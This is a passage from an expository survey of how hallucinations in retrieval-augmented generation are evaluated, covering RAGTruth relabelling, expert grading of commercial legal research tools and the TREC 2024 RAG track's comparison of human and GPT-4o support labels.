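Ordinary training on labelled examples brought the same small model to 84.7, so the teacher contributed little to the gain on whole responses. Scores also vary between training runs. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth five times. Four runs scored between 77.5 and 79.6, and one failed, scoring 41.4. A difference of a point or two between published detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

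Overall scores also don't show how results differ between tasks. On question answering, SOPO's response-level F1 is 72.7, while Grounded in Context, a 2025 detector, scored 90.1. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to check names, numbers and noun phrases against the passages. The detector beat eleven other methods in the paper's own comparison, but its best F1 on RAGTruth was 76.9, slightly below the figure Niu and colleagues reported two years earlier.

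Part of a detector's score on RAGTruth may come from recognising the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the RAGTruth tasks may correlate with the labels, because hallucinations are much more frequent in the business overviews. The effect could be large, since a rule that flagged every business overview and nothing else would have an F1 of about 61% across the whole corpus, close to GPT-4-turbo's score on the test responses.

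Conflicts may be particularly hard to find. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, built a detector that hides each word of an answer and tests whether the source text is enough to recover it. In a sample that one of them checked by hand, the detector caught 59 of 71 baseless words but only 9 of 41 conflicting ones. They calculated that hallucinations make up 4.1% of the characters in the test answers and summaries, so even a detector that rarely flags acceptable text can have low precision.

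### Relabelling the test responses

GPT-5 found 71.1% of the labelled characters, but only 30.7% of the characters it flagged had a label. The labels are probably incomplete, so the second figure may understate how often its flags were correct.

In 2025, Blue Guardrails released RAGTruth++, a new set of labels for 408 of the test answers and summaries. Two annotators reviewed each one independently, and the number of spans labelled as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks an answer claim by claim. It also extends the relabelling to 2,675 test responses from all three tasks, in a set called RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 of these responses. Two of the researchers then reviewed those responses and left the labels on the others unchanged.

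They added 3,540 spans and found hallucinations in 676 responses that had no labels before. This raised the share of test-set responses labelled as hallucinated from about 35% to nearly 59%. Some of the added spans mark clear errors by the model. In one case, the source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another response changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe.

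Annotators could plausibly miss errors this small. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators for a similar corpus with longer documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator's labels were correct about 77% of the time, and labels that two annotators agreed on were correct 89% of the time.

The new labels change the scores of existing detectors considerably. LettuceDetect, a small model that classifies each word or piece of a word, appears in the results for all three versions:

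| Labels | Responses: precision / recall / F1 (%) | Spans: precision / recall / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth | 80.4 / 78.1 / 79.2 | 64.9 / 54.0 / 58.9 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 90.7 / 54.5 / 68.1 | 72.7 / 29.4 / 41.9 |
| RAGTruth++ | 92.1 / 23.3 / 37.1 | 91.2 / 13.5 / 23.5 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because RAGTruth++ excludes the business overviews and Yu and colleagues do not specify which size of LettuceDetect they ran. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the original labels were incomplete. Some of the detector's apparent false positives become correct flags, which raises precision, but the detector missed many of the newly labelled errors.

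The ranking of methods can change too. On the original labels, trained detectors beat prompted language models. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt reached a response-level F1 of 72.7%, almost double LettuceDetect's. A detector trained on the original labels has probably learned to miss the errors that the original annotators missed. Yu and colleagues' own detector scored highest on both new versions, with 77.6% on RAGTruth++ and 84.5% on RAGTruth-Enhance. They did not test GPT-5, so their results can't be used to determine how many of GPT-5's false positives were real errors.

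There are two reasons for caution about RAGTruth-Enhance. First, Yu and colleagues report that the language model flagged 1,546 responses and that the labels of 1,546 responses were changed after review. If both figures are right, the two reviewers changed at least some of the labels on every flagged response, which suggests that the model's flags may have influenced them. Second, the review favours detectors that resemble the model that chose the cases. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme version of this bias by replacing their human test labels with a language model's, and the F1 of the same prompted judge rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The bias in RAGTruth-Enhance should be smaller, since people made the final decisions.

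Mulakkayala and colleagues provide further, though weak, evidence that the original labels are incomplete. They used three LLM judges to check 176 responses that RAGTruth marks as clean, and the judges labelled 74%, 78% and 98% of them hallucinatory. However, a detector had already flagged all 176, and the strictest judge flagged almost every response it was given.

### Wrong, outdated and one-sided passages

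More careful labelling cannot correct an error in the retrieved passages. Yamada and Arase reproduce a RAGTruth example in which, according to the passage, the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees. A model's answer put the threshold at "twenty or more", which is a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage. But the passage is also wrong, since the Act covers employers with 15 or more employees. An answer that repeated "four to fifteen" would have passed, and would have misled an employer with 200 employees.

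The same thing happens when a passage is out of date. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a faithfulness test covers factual errors only if the source text is accurate, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss errors that the passages support.

A one-sided set of passages is harder to notice because every sentence in it may be true. Suppose the retriever in the four-day-week example had returned only passage 1. The assistant could then answer that sales per employee rose 3%, and an annotator would find nothing to mark. Neither the manager nor the annotator would learn that customers were waiting longer for support. To discover the omission, the annotator would have to search the firm's other documents, which takes much longer than comparing an answer with the retrieved passages.

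RAGTruth's label definitions include no rule for passages that contradict one another, such as the pages about *Prison Break*. Yu and colleagues report that their detector sometimes flags faithful answers when the retrieved text contradicts itself.

### Fair inferences from a passage

Annotators must also decide how far an answer may go beyond the wording of the source. One RAGTruth passage has instructions for stirring onions, cheese and bacon into mashed potatoes. A model wrote "cooked onions", and the annotators labelled "cooked" as subtle baseless information, though a cook might consider it obvious. Ding and colleagues point out that labelling guidelines often don't specify how much common sense or outside knowledge annotators may use, and that annotators differ in cultural background and expertise.

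RAGTruth is inconsistent about whether an inference counts as a hallucination. Its definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details, insights, or sentiments", but the prompt that Niu and colleagues gave to the LLM judges accepts inferences, defining baseless information as anything "not substantiated by or inferred from the passages". This may explain some of the disagreement between judges and annotators, but probably not much, since the judges flagged far more than the annotators did even though their prompt was more lenient about inferences.

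The relabelling had the same problem. Yu and colleagues classify 39% of their added spans as unsupported generalisations and another 18% as inferences stated as fact. In one example, a source discussing whether a fraternity could sue a magazine for defamation noted that the fraternity would need to establish damages. The model wrote that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm", which clearly goes beyond the source. In another, the source called one country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the model called it a "common route", which many readers would accept. More than half of the new labels therefore depend partly on how strict the reviewers' rule was.

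Sentence D in the four-day-week example, "On balance, the trial succeeded", is this kind of disputed case. By the annotators' definition it is an inferred insight, and they would probably mark it as subtle baseless information. A judge using the RAGTruth prompt could accept it as an inference from the 3% rise in sales, or flag it because waiting times rose.

Suppose passage 1 also included the firm's aim for the trial, which was to raise sales per employee even if customers had to wait a little longer. D would then be a fair inference, and most annotators would accept it. Without that sentence, an annotator who accepts D has to assume the aim, so the label reflects the annotator's priorities as well as the passages.

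A guideline could require annotators to flag every overall verdict that the passages do not state. Annotators would probably agree more often, but the rule would also penalise an assistant for answering the manager's question, which was whether the trial went well. The assistant could avoid the flag by reporting both figures and explaining that the verdict depends on how the firm weighs them.

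## Legal research tools: expert grading of open-ended answers

An annotator who compares an answer only with the retrieved passages may not notice that a passage is out of date. This is a particular problem in law, because legal databases keep judgments that later courts have overturned. Before relying on a judgment, a lawyer has to check that it exists, supports the point, and still applies.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, graded AI answers in roughly this way. In spring 2024 they tested three commercial RAG tools for American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison. Both companies have released newer products since, so the error rates are out of date. The grading scheme is still useful because it covers whether the retrieved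 text was the right text to rely on, which RAGTruth leaves out.

### Why a legal question may have no settled answer

Much of American law comes from court opinions, each of which interprets earlier ones. The answer to a legal question may have to draw on several opinions, and it can vary by place and date. Most federal appeals courts cover a region called a circuit, and two circuits can interpret the same statute in opposite ways. One query in the study is whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate an employee whose disability makes commuting difficult, and the correct answer may be different in other circuits.

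Sometimes no document settles a legal question. The courts may never have considered a situation like the client's, or their rulings may conflict. A lawyer can argue that one reading is stronger, but another competent lawyer may disagree.

A retriever usually returns something whether or not it applies, and similar wording doesn't reliably show that a source is relevant. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" when asked to define the unrelated "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. When asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. The system would have had to do some of the legal analysis before it could find the right documents.

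### Grading the answer and then its citations

Graders first decide whether an answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal, then check the citations of correct answers. A grounded answer cites applicable legal sources for its key points. A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not apply or does not support the point, and an ungrounded answer leaves a key point without a citation.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate the scheme with possible answers to the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

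| Answer | Correctness | Citations | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

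A hallucination in this study is therefore an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. An ungrounded answer doesn't count because it makes no false claim about a source.

Under this scheme, any false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement is immaterial to the question. But an answer that omits something relevant still counts as correct if everything in it is true.

### What "grounded" means to a lawyer

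Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to whatever the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues also require that a lawyer could properly rely on the source for that question. If the retriever supplies a judgment from the wrong jurisdiction, they call the answer misgrounded even if the model summarises the judgment accurately.

When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia. The retriever had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The answer's description of the plaintiff's failed attempt to appeal came from the retrieved document, so a faithfulness check would pass it and flag only the claim that Wilgarten wrote the opinion. A check that the cited case exists would find no error. The whole answer is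 worthless to a lawyer because no document could show what a fictional judge wrote.

In an answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI stated that courts apply the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but the case described the old test. The answer may have been faithful to the retrieved text even though it was wrong about the law.

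Magesh and colleagues attributed 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to inapplicable authority, compared with 34% for Ask Practical Law AI and 23% for Westlaw. A detector that only compares answers with retrieved passages could miss many of these errors. The percentages are informed guesses, because the tools list the retrieved documents but do not show which parts reached the model.

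Other errors would be visible to anyone who read the cited case. Westlaw's answer to one query said a court had recognised that players of the online game *Second Life* own the digital content they create. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the game's developer, the defendant.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a similar standard for legal AI in general. Under this standard, the cited authority must be real and must also justify the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding.

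### The queries and the second grader

The researchers wrote or collected 202 queries in four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including some from practice bar exams
- 70 questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
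- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

They registered the queries publicly before running them, so they could not pick only queries that the tools got wrong. They made small edits to a few queries afterwards, but leaving those out hardly changes the results for the legal tools.

For most queries, the graders had a reference to check answers against, such as an exam answer key or an article describing how circuit courts disagreed. For the rest, they relied on their own knowledge. Unlike a program that counts the words an answer shares with the key, they could accept a true detail missing from the key and reject an answer that reached the right conclusion from the wrong case.

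Three people graded the answers. A fourth then graded a sample of 48, using only the written instructions and without seeing the first labels. The two sets of final labels matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for such complicated material, but the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

### Results from spring 2024

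The percentages below come from the study's published counts. The second hallucination rate excludes incomplete answers, so it is the share of hallucinations among answers that included citations or made a false statement.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
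| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% | 175 |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% | not reported |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, often had no usable answer. When it did answer, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more often, so the rate means little without the share of incomplete answers.

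GPT-4 had the highest hallucination rate, which suggests that retrieval reduced hallucinations, but it was also accurate more often than either Thomson Reuters tool. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the tools differed in other ways and the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have encouraged it to guess.

The queries were also deliberately difficult, so the figures are not an estimate of how often a lawyer would have encountered a hallucination in ordinary work. They do show that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations, contrary to what some vendors had suggested.

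### Why longer answers have higher hallucination rates

Because one false statement is enough to fail an answer, a longer answer has more chances to fail. Suppose each claim has the same independent chance p of being wrong. The probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. A system that gives 20-claim answers would therefore appear almost twice as unreliable as one that gives 10-claim answers, although its individual claims are just as likely to be right.

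Westlaw's answers were on average twice as long as Ask Practical Law AI's, and its overall hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 17% for Ask Practical Law AI. These rates match the calculation only by coincidence, because Ask Practical Law AI's low rate came from its many incomplete answers. Without those answers, its rate was slightly higher than Westlaw's, despite its shorter answers.

Length probably explains more of the difference between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated 21% of the time and Westlaw 44%. The formula predicts that Lexis+ AI's rate would rise to about 31% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's and it made errors at the same rate per word. Length could therefore account for a little less than half of the gap. This may overstate the effect of length, because errors in the same answer are not independent. A model that misreads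 one judgment may make several false claims about it, and extra length then adds less risk than the formula predicts.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the share of claims that are wrong. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) provides 968 manually validated claims for this purpose, and evaluators in the TREC RAG track check each sentence against its citation. But counting claims can hide a serious error. An answer with 19 correct background statements and one wrong conclusion has an error rate of only 5%, yet a client who follows its advice may lose the case.

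### The vendors' replies

The vendors disputed the definition of a hallucination and the choice of questions. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that the links lead to real documents. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites, in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination". He also pointed out that the company had released a better version since the tests. Magesh and colleagues reply that under the narrow definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still count as free of hallucinations.

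Thomson Reuters had a stronger complaint about the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the company's main research tool. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and the company had refused. It granted access after the first results appeared, and the researchers added the tool to the study in May 2024.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer resolved disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study's error rate was higher because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. This is plausible, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. But the reply doesn't include the test questions or the grades, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the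 difference comes from the questions and how much from more lenient grading.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) also objects to treating every error alike. Dahn prefers the word "errors" to "hallucinations" and separates wrong references in correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and answers that are entirely wrong. Dahn considers the first two fairly harmless because a lawyer who reads the cited law will notice them. Magesh and colleagues think a real but misleading citation may be more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot.

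A later court case supports their concern. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer for a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to staff. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that lawyers don't always make the checks Dahn's argument depends on.

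### Later evaluations

In July 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions to three legal research products, ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The results appear in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025).

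The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal products between 78% and 81%. The legal products had a clearer advantage on sources, averaging six points more than ChatGPT.

These scores are not comparable with the 65% accuracy of Lexis+ AI in 2024. An answer that reached the right conclusion but contained a minor error could still earn two of the three points for accuracy, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have labelled it a hallucination. Because of this partial credit, the share of responses with some error could be considerably higher than the "roughly one in five" that LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* derives from an accuracy score of about 80%.

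Longer answers could also score higher, because the Vals graders took points off for omissions. The lawyers tended to write short answers. When the question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers did better when a question required context. They recognised that a question about an "unlicensed broker" concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, partly because some of them took the question to be about real estate.

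Vals AI acknowledges that a legal research question does not always have a 100% correct answer that can be written in advance, so it treated each reference answer as a minimum and let graders accept correct answers that were more complete. The choice of products is a bigger weakness. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the scores may be higher than those of legal AI products in general.

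Neither the Vals scores nor the 2024 results show whether lawyers make more mistakes when they use these tools. LLRX also describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Those who used the RAG tool Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, and worked much faster.

Evaluations from 2026 show that the problem persists, though they measure different things. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that compare the law across US states. On questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI was 64% accurate, while a standard RAG system did better than both. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM and found problems in 66% of the answers. Those problems included answers that were too long or incomplete,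 so the figure is not a hallucination rate.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* replaces hand grading with an LLM judge. Lawyers write a list of required items for each question, averaging 9.35 items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the length of the list. A system that satisfied each item 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of questions with ten items.

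Replacing expert graders with a language model also risks inflating the scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. It rated their use of legal provisions and their logic far more highly than the exam committee did, and it missed many of the weaknesses the committee listed. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer ones may do better, but an evaluator would need to compare their grades with experts' grades to find out.

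### What experts can and cannot settle

Magesh and colleagues graded by hand because many of the errors were not visible in the cited document. A later case may have overruled the cited one, or the quoted sentence may be a passing remark rather than the court's binding decision. An expert can find the later case and tell a passing remark from a binding decision.

Expert grading takes a lot of work. The researchers had to submit the queries to the legal tools by hand and grade 808 answers, often reading the cited cases. This kept the sample small, so Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the rates for individual types of question are much less certain. The tools were also changing while the researchers tested them. Vals AI saved time by giving graders the reference answers and sources, but this made the grades depend more on what the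 law firms had written.

Experts can tell whether a legal question is really unsettled. One Lexis+ AI answer stated that the Eleventh Circuit had not decided which standard of causation applies when employees claim retaliation for taking medical leave. It cited three cases that seemed to conflict, but one was a recent controlling decision and the other two were older lower-court rulings. The graders labelled the answer a hallucination. Someone who only compared the answer with the three cases might have praised it for presenting both sides.

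The scheme is less helpful when the law is unsettled. A grader can reject an answer that presents a disputed rule as certain or misstates what a court decided. But an answer that accurately describes only the cases favouring one side could pass, because omissions do not make it incorrect. Most of the queries also avoid this difficulty. Questions about disagreements between circuits, for example, ask for the rule in one named circuit, which is usually settled even when there is no single national rule.

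Expert labels can also go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law in the Fifth Circuit can prohibit a person under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun. The graders labelled this a hallucination because the article the tool cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had found the federal ban on possession unconstitutional. In June 2024, soon after the tests, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. A grader today would probably accept the conclusion but would still have to reject the citation, because the article contradicts it.

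## The TREC RAG track: checking each sentence against its citation

Experts took a long time to grade legal answers by hand, partly because they had to decide whether each source was the right one to rely on. A narrower check is whether the cited passage supports the sentence. This requires careful reading but little expertise and no reference answer, so evaluators can use it for questions on almost any subject.

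The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has used this check on a large scale. In each part of TREC, called a track, research groups run their systems on the same questions and NIST's assessors grade the output. The assessors are usually contractors "with a strong background in analysis", according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*. TREC added a RAG track in 2024, and *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' labels with GPT-4o's.

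In this section, a hallucination is a sentence whose cited passage does not support it. This test is stricter than RAGTruth's in one way, because a sentence that cites the wrong passage fails even if another retrieved passage supports it.

### The 2024 questions and submissions

The organisers took the questions from recent Bing search logs, choosing ones multifaceted and subjective enough to need long answers. One was "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". That question has no single correct answer, but a system can still report what magazines have written about it and cite them.

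Systems drew on a collection of about 113.5 million web passages. Groups could search the collection themselves or start from a list of passages that the organisers had retrieved. They had to split each answer into sentences, and each sentence could cite up to 20 passages.

The groups submitted 146 runs, where a run is one system's answers to all the questions. NIST did not have the resources to grade them all, so the assessors graded up to two runs per group for each of the two ways of taking part, or 45 runs in total. They completed 36 questions, which gave 10,907 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited.

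### Three grades of support

Assessors gave each pair one of three grades:

- Full support: the passage backs all the information in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage backs some of the information but not the rest.
- No support: the passage backs none of it.

A sentence without a citation counts as having no support. GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time and chose from the same three grades. One test suggested in its prompt was whether the sentence would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. This is helpful because it tests whether the passage supports the sentence, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

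One answer about Taylor Swift said that her relationship with John Mayer inspired the song "Dear John". The cited article reported that she wrote it about their break-up, and both the assessor and GPT-4o chose full support. Another sentence said that Mayer was 11 years older, had a reputation as a playboy and left Swift feeling taken advantage of. The cited passage covered the age gap and the reputation but not her feelings, and both chose partial support.

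The scale has no separate grade for contradiction. In the four-day-week example, "Support waiting times fell" would get "no support" when checked against the passage reporting that they rose, the same grade as a sentence that cites an irrelevant page. "Partial support" is also broad, covering both a sentence with one invented detail among many correct ones and a sentence that is mostly invented.

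### Weighted precision and recall

To score a whole answer, the organisers give each sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. They then calculate:

weighted precision = total points / number of sentences with a citation

weighted recall = total points / number of sentences

Thakur and colleagues give the example of an answer with three sentences. The first has partial support, the second has full support and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

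Precision and recall are equal when every sentence has a citation. Among the organisers' baseline runs, one built with GPT-4o had a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.401, while one built with Command R+ had a precision of 0.642 and a recall of 0.583. The citations in the two runs were about equally good, but GPT-4o left more sentences without one.

Recall can be unfairly low for answers to open-ended questions, because they often begin with a general statement or end with a conclusion drawn from everything before it. These sentences lower recall if the system doesn't attach a citation to them.

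A disputed conclusion can also change both scores considerably. Suppose that in the four-day-week answer, sentence A cites the passage on sales, B cites the passage on waiting times, C has no citation, and D ("On balance, the trial succeeded") cites the passage on sales. A earns 1 point, and B and C earn nothing. The scores then depend on how the assessor grades D:

| Grade for D | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
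|---|---|---|
| Full support | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Partial support | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| No support | 0.33 | 0.25 |

### How often assessors and GPT-4o agreed

For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. GPT-4o was more generous than the assessors in both cases:

| | Pairs | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
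| Assessors, from scratch | 6,742 | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 6,742 | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |
| Assessors, shown GPT-4o's label | 4,165 | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 4,165 | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 |

When the assessors labeled pairs from scratch, they chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o. The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. When the assessors saw GPT-4o's label, agreement rose to 72% and kappa to about 0.57.

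Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. When the assessor graded from scratch, only about 7% of the pairs got full support from one grader and no support from the other. The most common disagreement, at 15% of pairs, was where GPT-4o graded the sentence as partly supported and the assessor graded it as unsupported.

These figures also show that a developer who used GPT-4o to remove unsupported sentences would leave most of them in place, judging by the assessors' labels. Assessors gave the same label to about 76% of the pairs that GPT-4o labelled "no support", but GPT-4o found only about 39% of the pairs that assessors labelled that way. This assumes that the assessors were right, which was often doubtful.

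### Re-judging 537 disagreements

To find out which label was right, Thakur and colleagues randomly selected about 15 disagreements per question, 537 in total, and had an independent human judge and a second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label them from scratch. The human judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Among the pairs that the assessors had labelled from scratch, the judge matched GPT-4o 51% of the time, the assessor 31% of the time, and neither 18% of the time.

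The conference paper on the same study, by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, includes these kappas:

| | From scratch: with GPT-4o | From scratch: with the assessor | Label shown: with GPT-4o | Label shown: with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

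A kappa of −0.03 means that the two people reading the same sentences agreed no better than chance, but the way the sample was selected lowers kappa. It contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so a third judge can match at most one of them on each pair. It also leaves out all the easy pairs, on which everyone would probably have agreed. The same selection would lower the kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors from about 0.33, across all the pairs labelled from scratch, to about −0.4, because they never agree on the selected pairs.

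If the independent judge had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, a rough calculation puts the judge's overall agreement at about 78% with GPT-4o and 70% with the assessor. These are upper limits, but they suggest that GPT-4o's advantage would be much smaller over the whole set than the kappas imply.

The assessors and GPT-4o made different kinds of errors. Assessors sometimes overlooked the relevant text. For example, an assessor chose "no support" for a statement that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though that exact information was in the passage. An assessor also chose full support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles, although the cited text did not back it. The researchers suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o tended to miss unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and to give partial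 support to a sentence that only shared the passage's theme. It also treated police and security specialists as the same thing.

The correct label is sometimes debatable. One sentence claimed that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, and the cited passage reported this about Mayer. The researchers judged this to be full support and counted GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake. But the highlighted passage concerned one partner, so partial support seems just as reasonable.

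The judges also seem to have used different thresholds for the grades. Among the 537 pairs, the independent judge chose full support for 50%, both language models chose partial support for about half, and the original assessors chose no support for 47%. The independent judge was more lenient than GPT-4o, but one extra opinion can't establish which of them applied the grades correctly. Having two assessors label a random sample of all the pairs would have shown how much people normally disagree on this task.

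Llama's high agreement with GPT-4o is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because language models may interpret sentences in similar ways and make similar mistakes. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a second person.

### Did GPT-4o's label influence the assessors?

Agreement was 16 percentage points higher when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. They may have accepted plausible labels without checking them closely, or the label may have prompted them to look again and find text they had missed. The questions also differed, so easier questions could explain some of the increase.

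There is good evidence from another task that people adopt the labels they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers identified themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw suggestions from a language model often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They were no faster, but they reported more confidence in their work. When the same model was evaluated against these labels, its measured performance went up.

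NIST's assessors were trained in the task, and checking a sentence against a text leaves less room for interpretation than identifying themes. They also rejected GPT-4o's label 28% of the time. Still, the largest change was in borderline cases, where a suggestion is hardest to reject. Pairs that GPT-4o labelled "partial" and the assessor labelled "none" fell from 15% to 8.5%, while pairs that GPT-4o labelled "full" and the assessor labelled "none" stayed at about 6%. We would expect this pattern if the assessors corrected obvious mistakes and let borderline labels stand.

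The re-judging gives little sign that seeing GPT-4o's label made the assessors more accurate. Where assessors saw the label and still disagreed with it, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor only 37%. If seeing the label had mainly helped assessors find text they had missed, most of these disagreements should have been GPT-4o's mistakes.

To separate influence from real improvement, the researchers would have needed different assessors to label the same pairs with and without GPT-4o's label. Until someone does this, the 56% figure is the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and people agree independently. An evaluator who wants to test a judge should collect the human labels before showing assessors the judge's labels.

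Showing the label may not be worthwhile. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied how assessors in the same track graded the relevance of passages to a question. Help from a language model did not appear to bring the results closer to those of fully manual grading.

### Checking only the first citation

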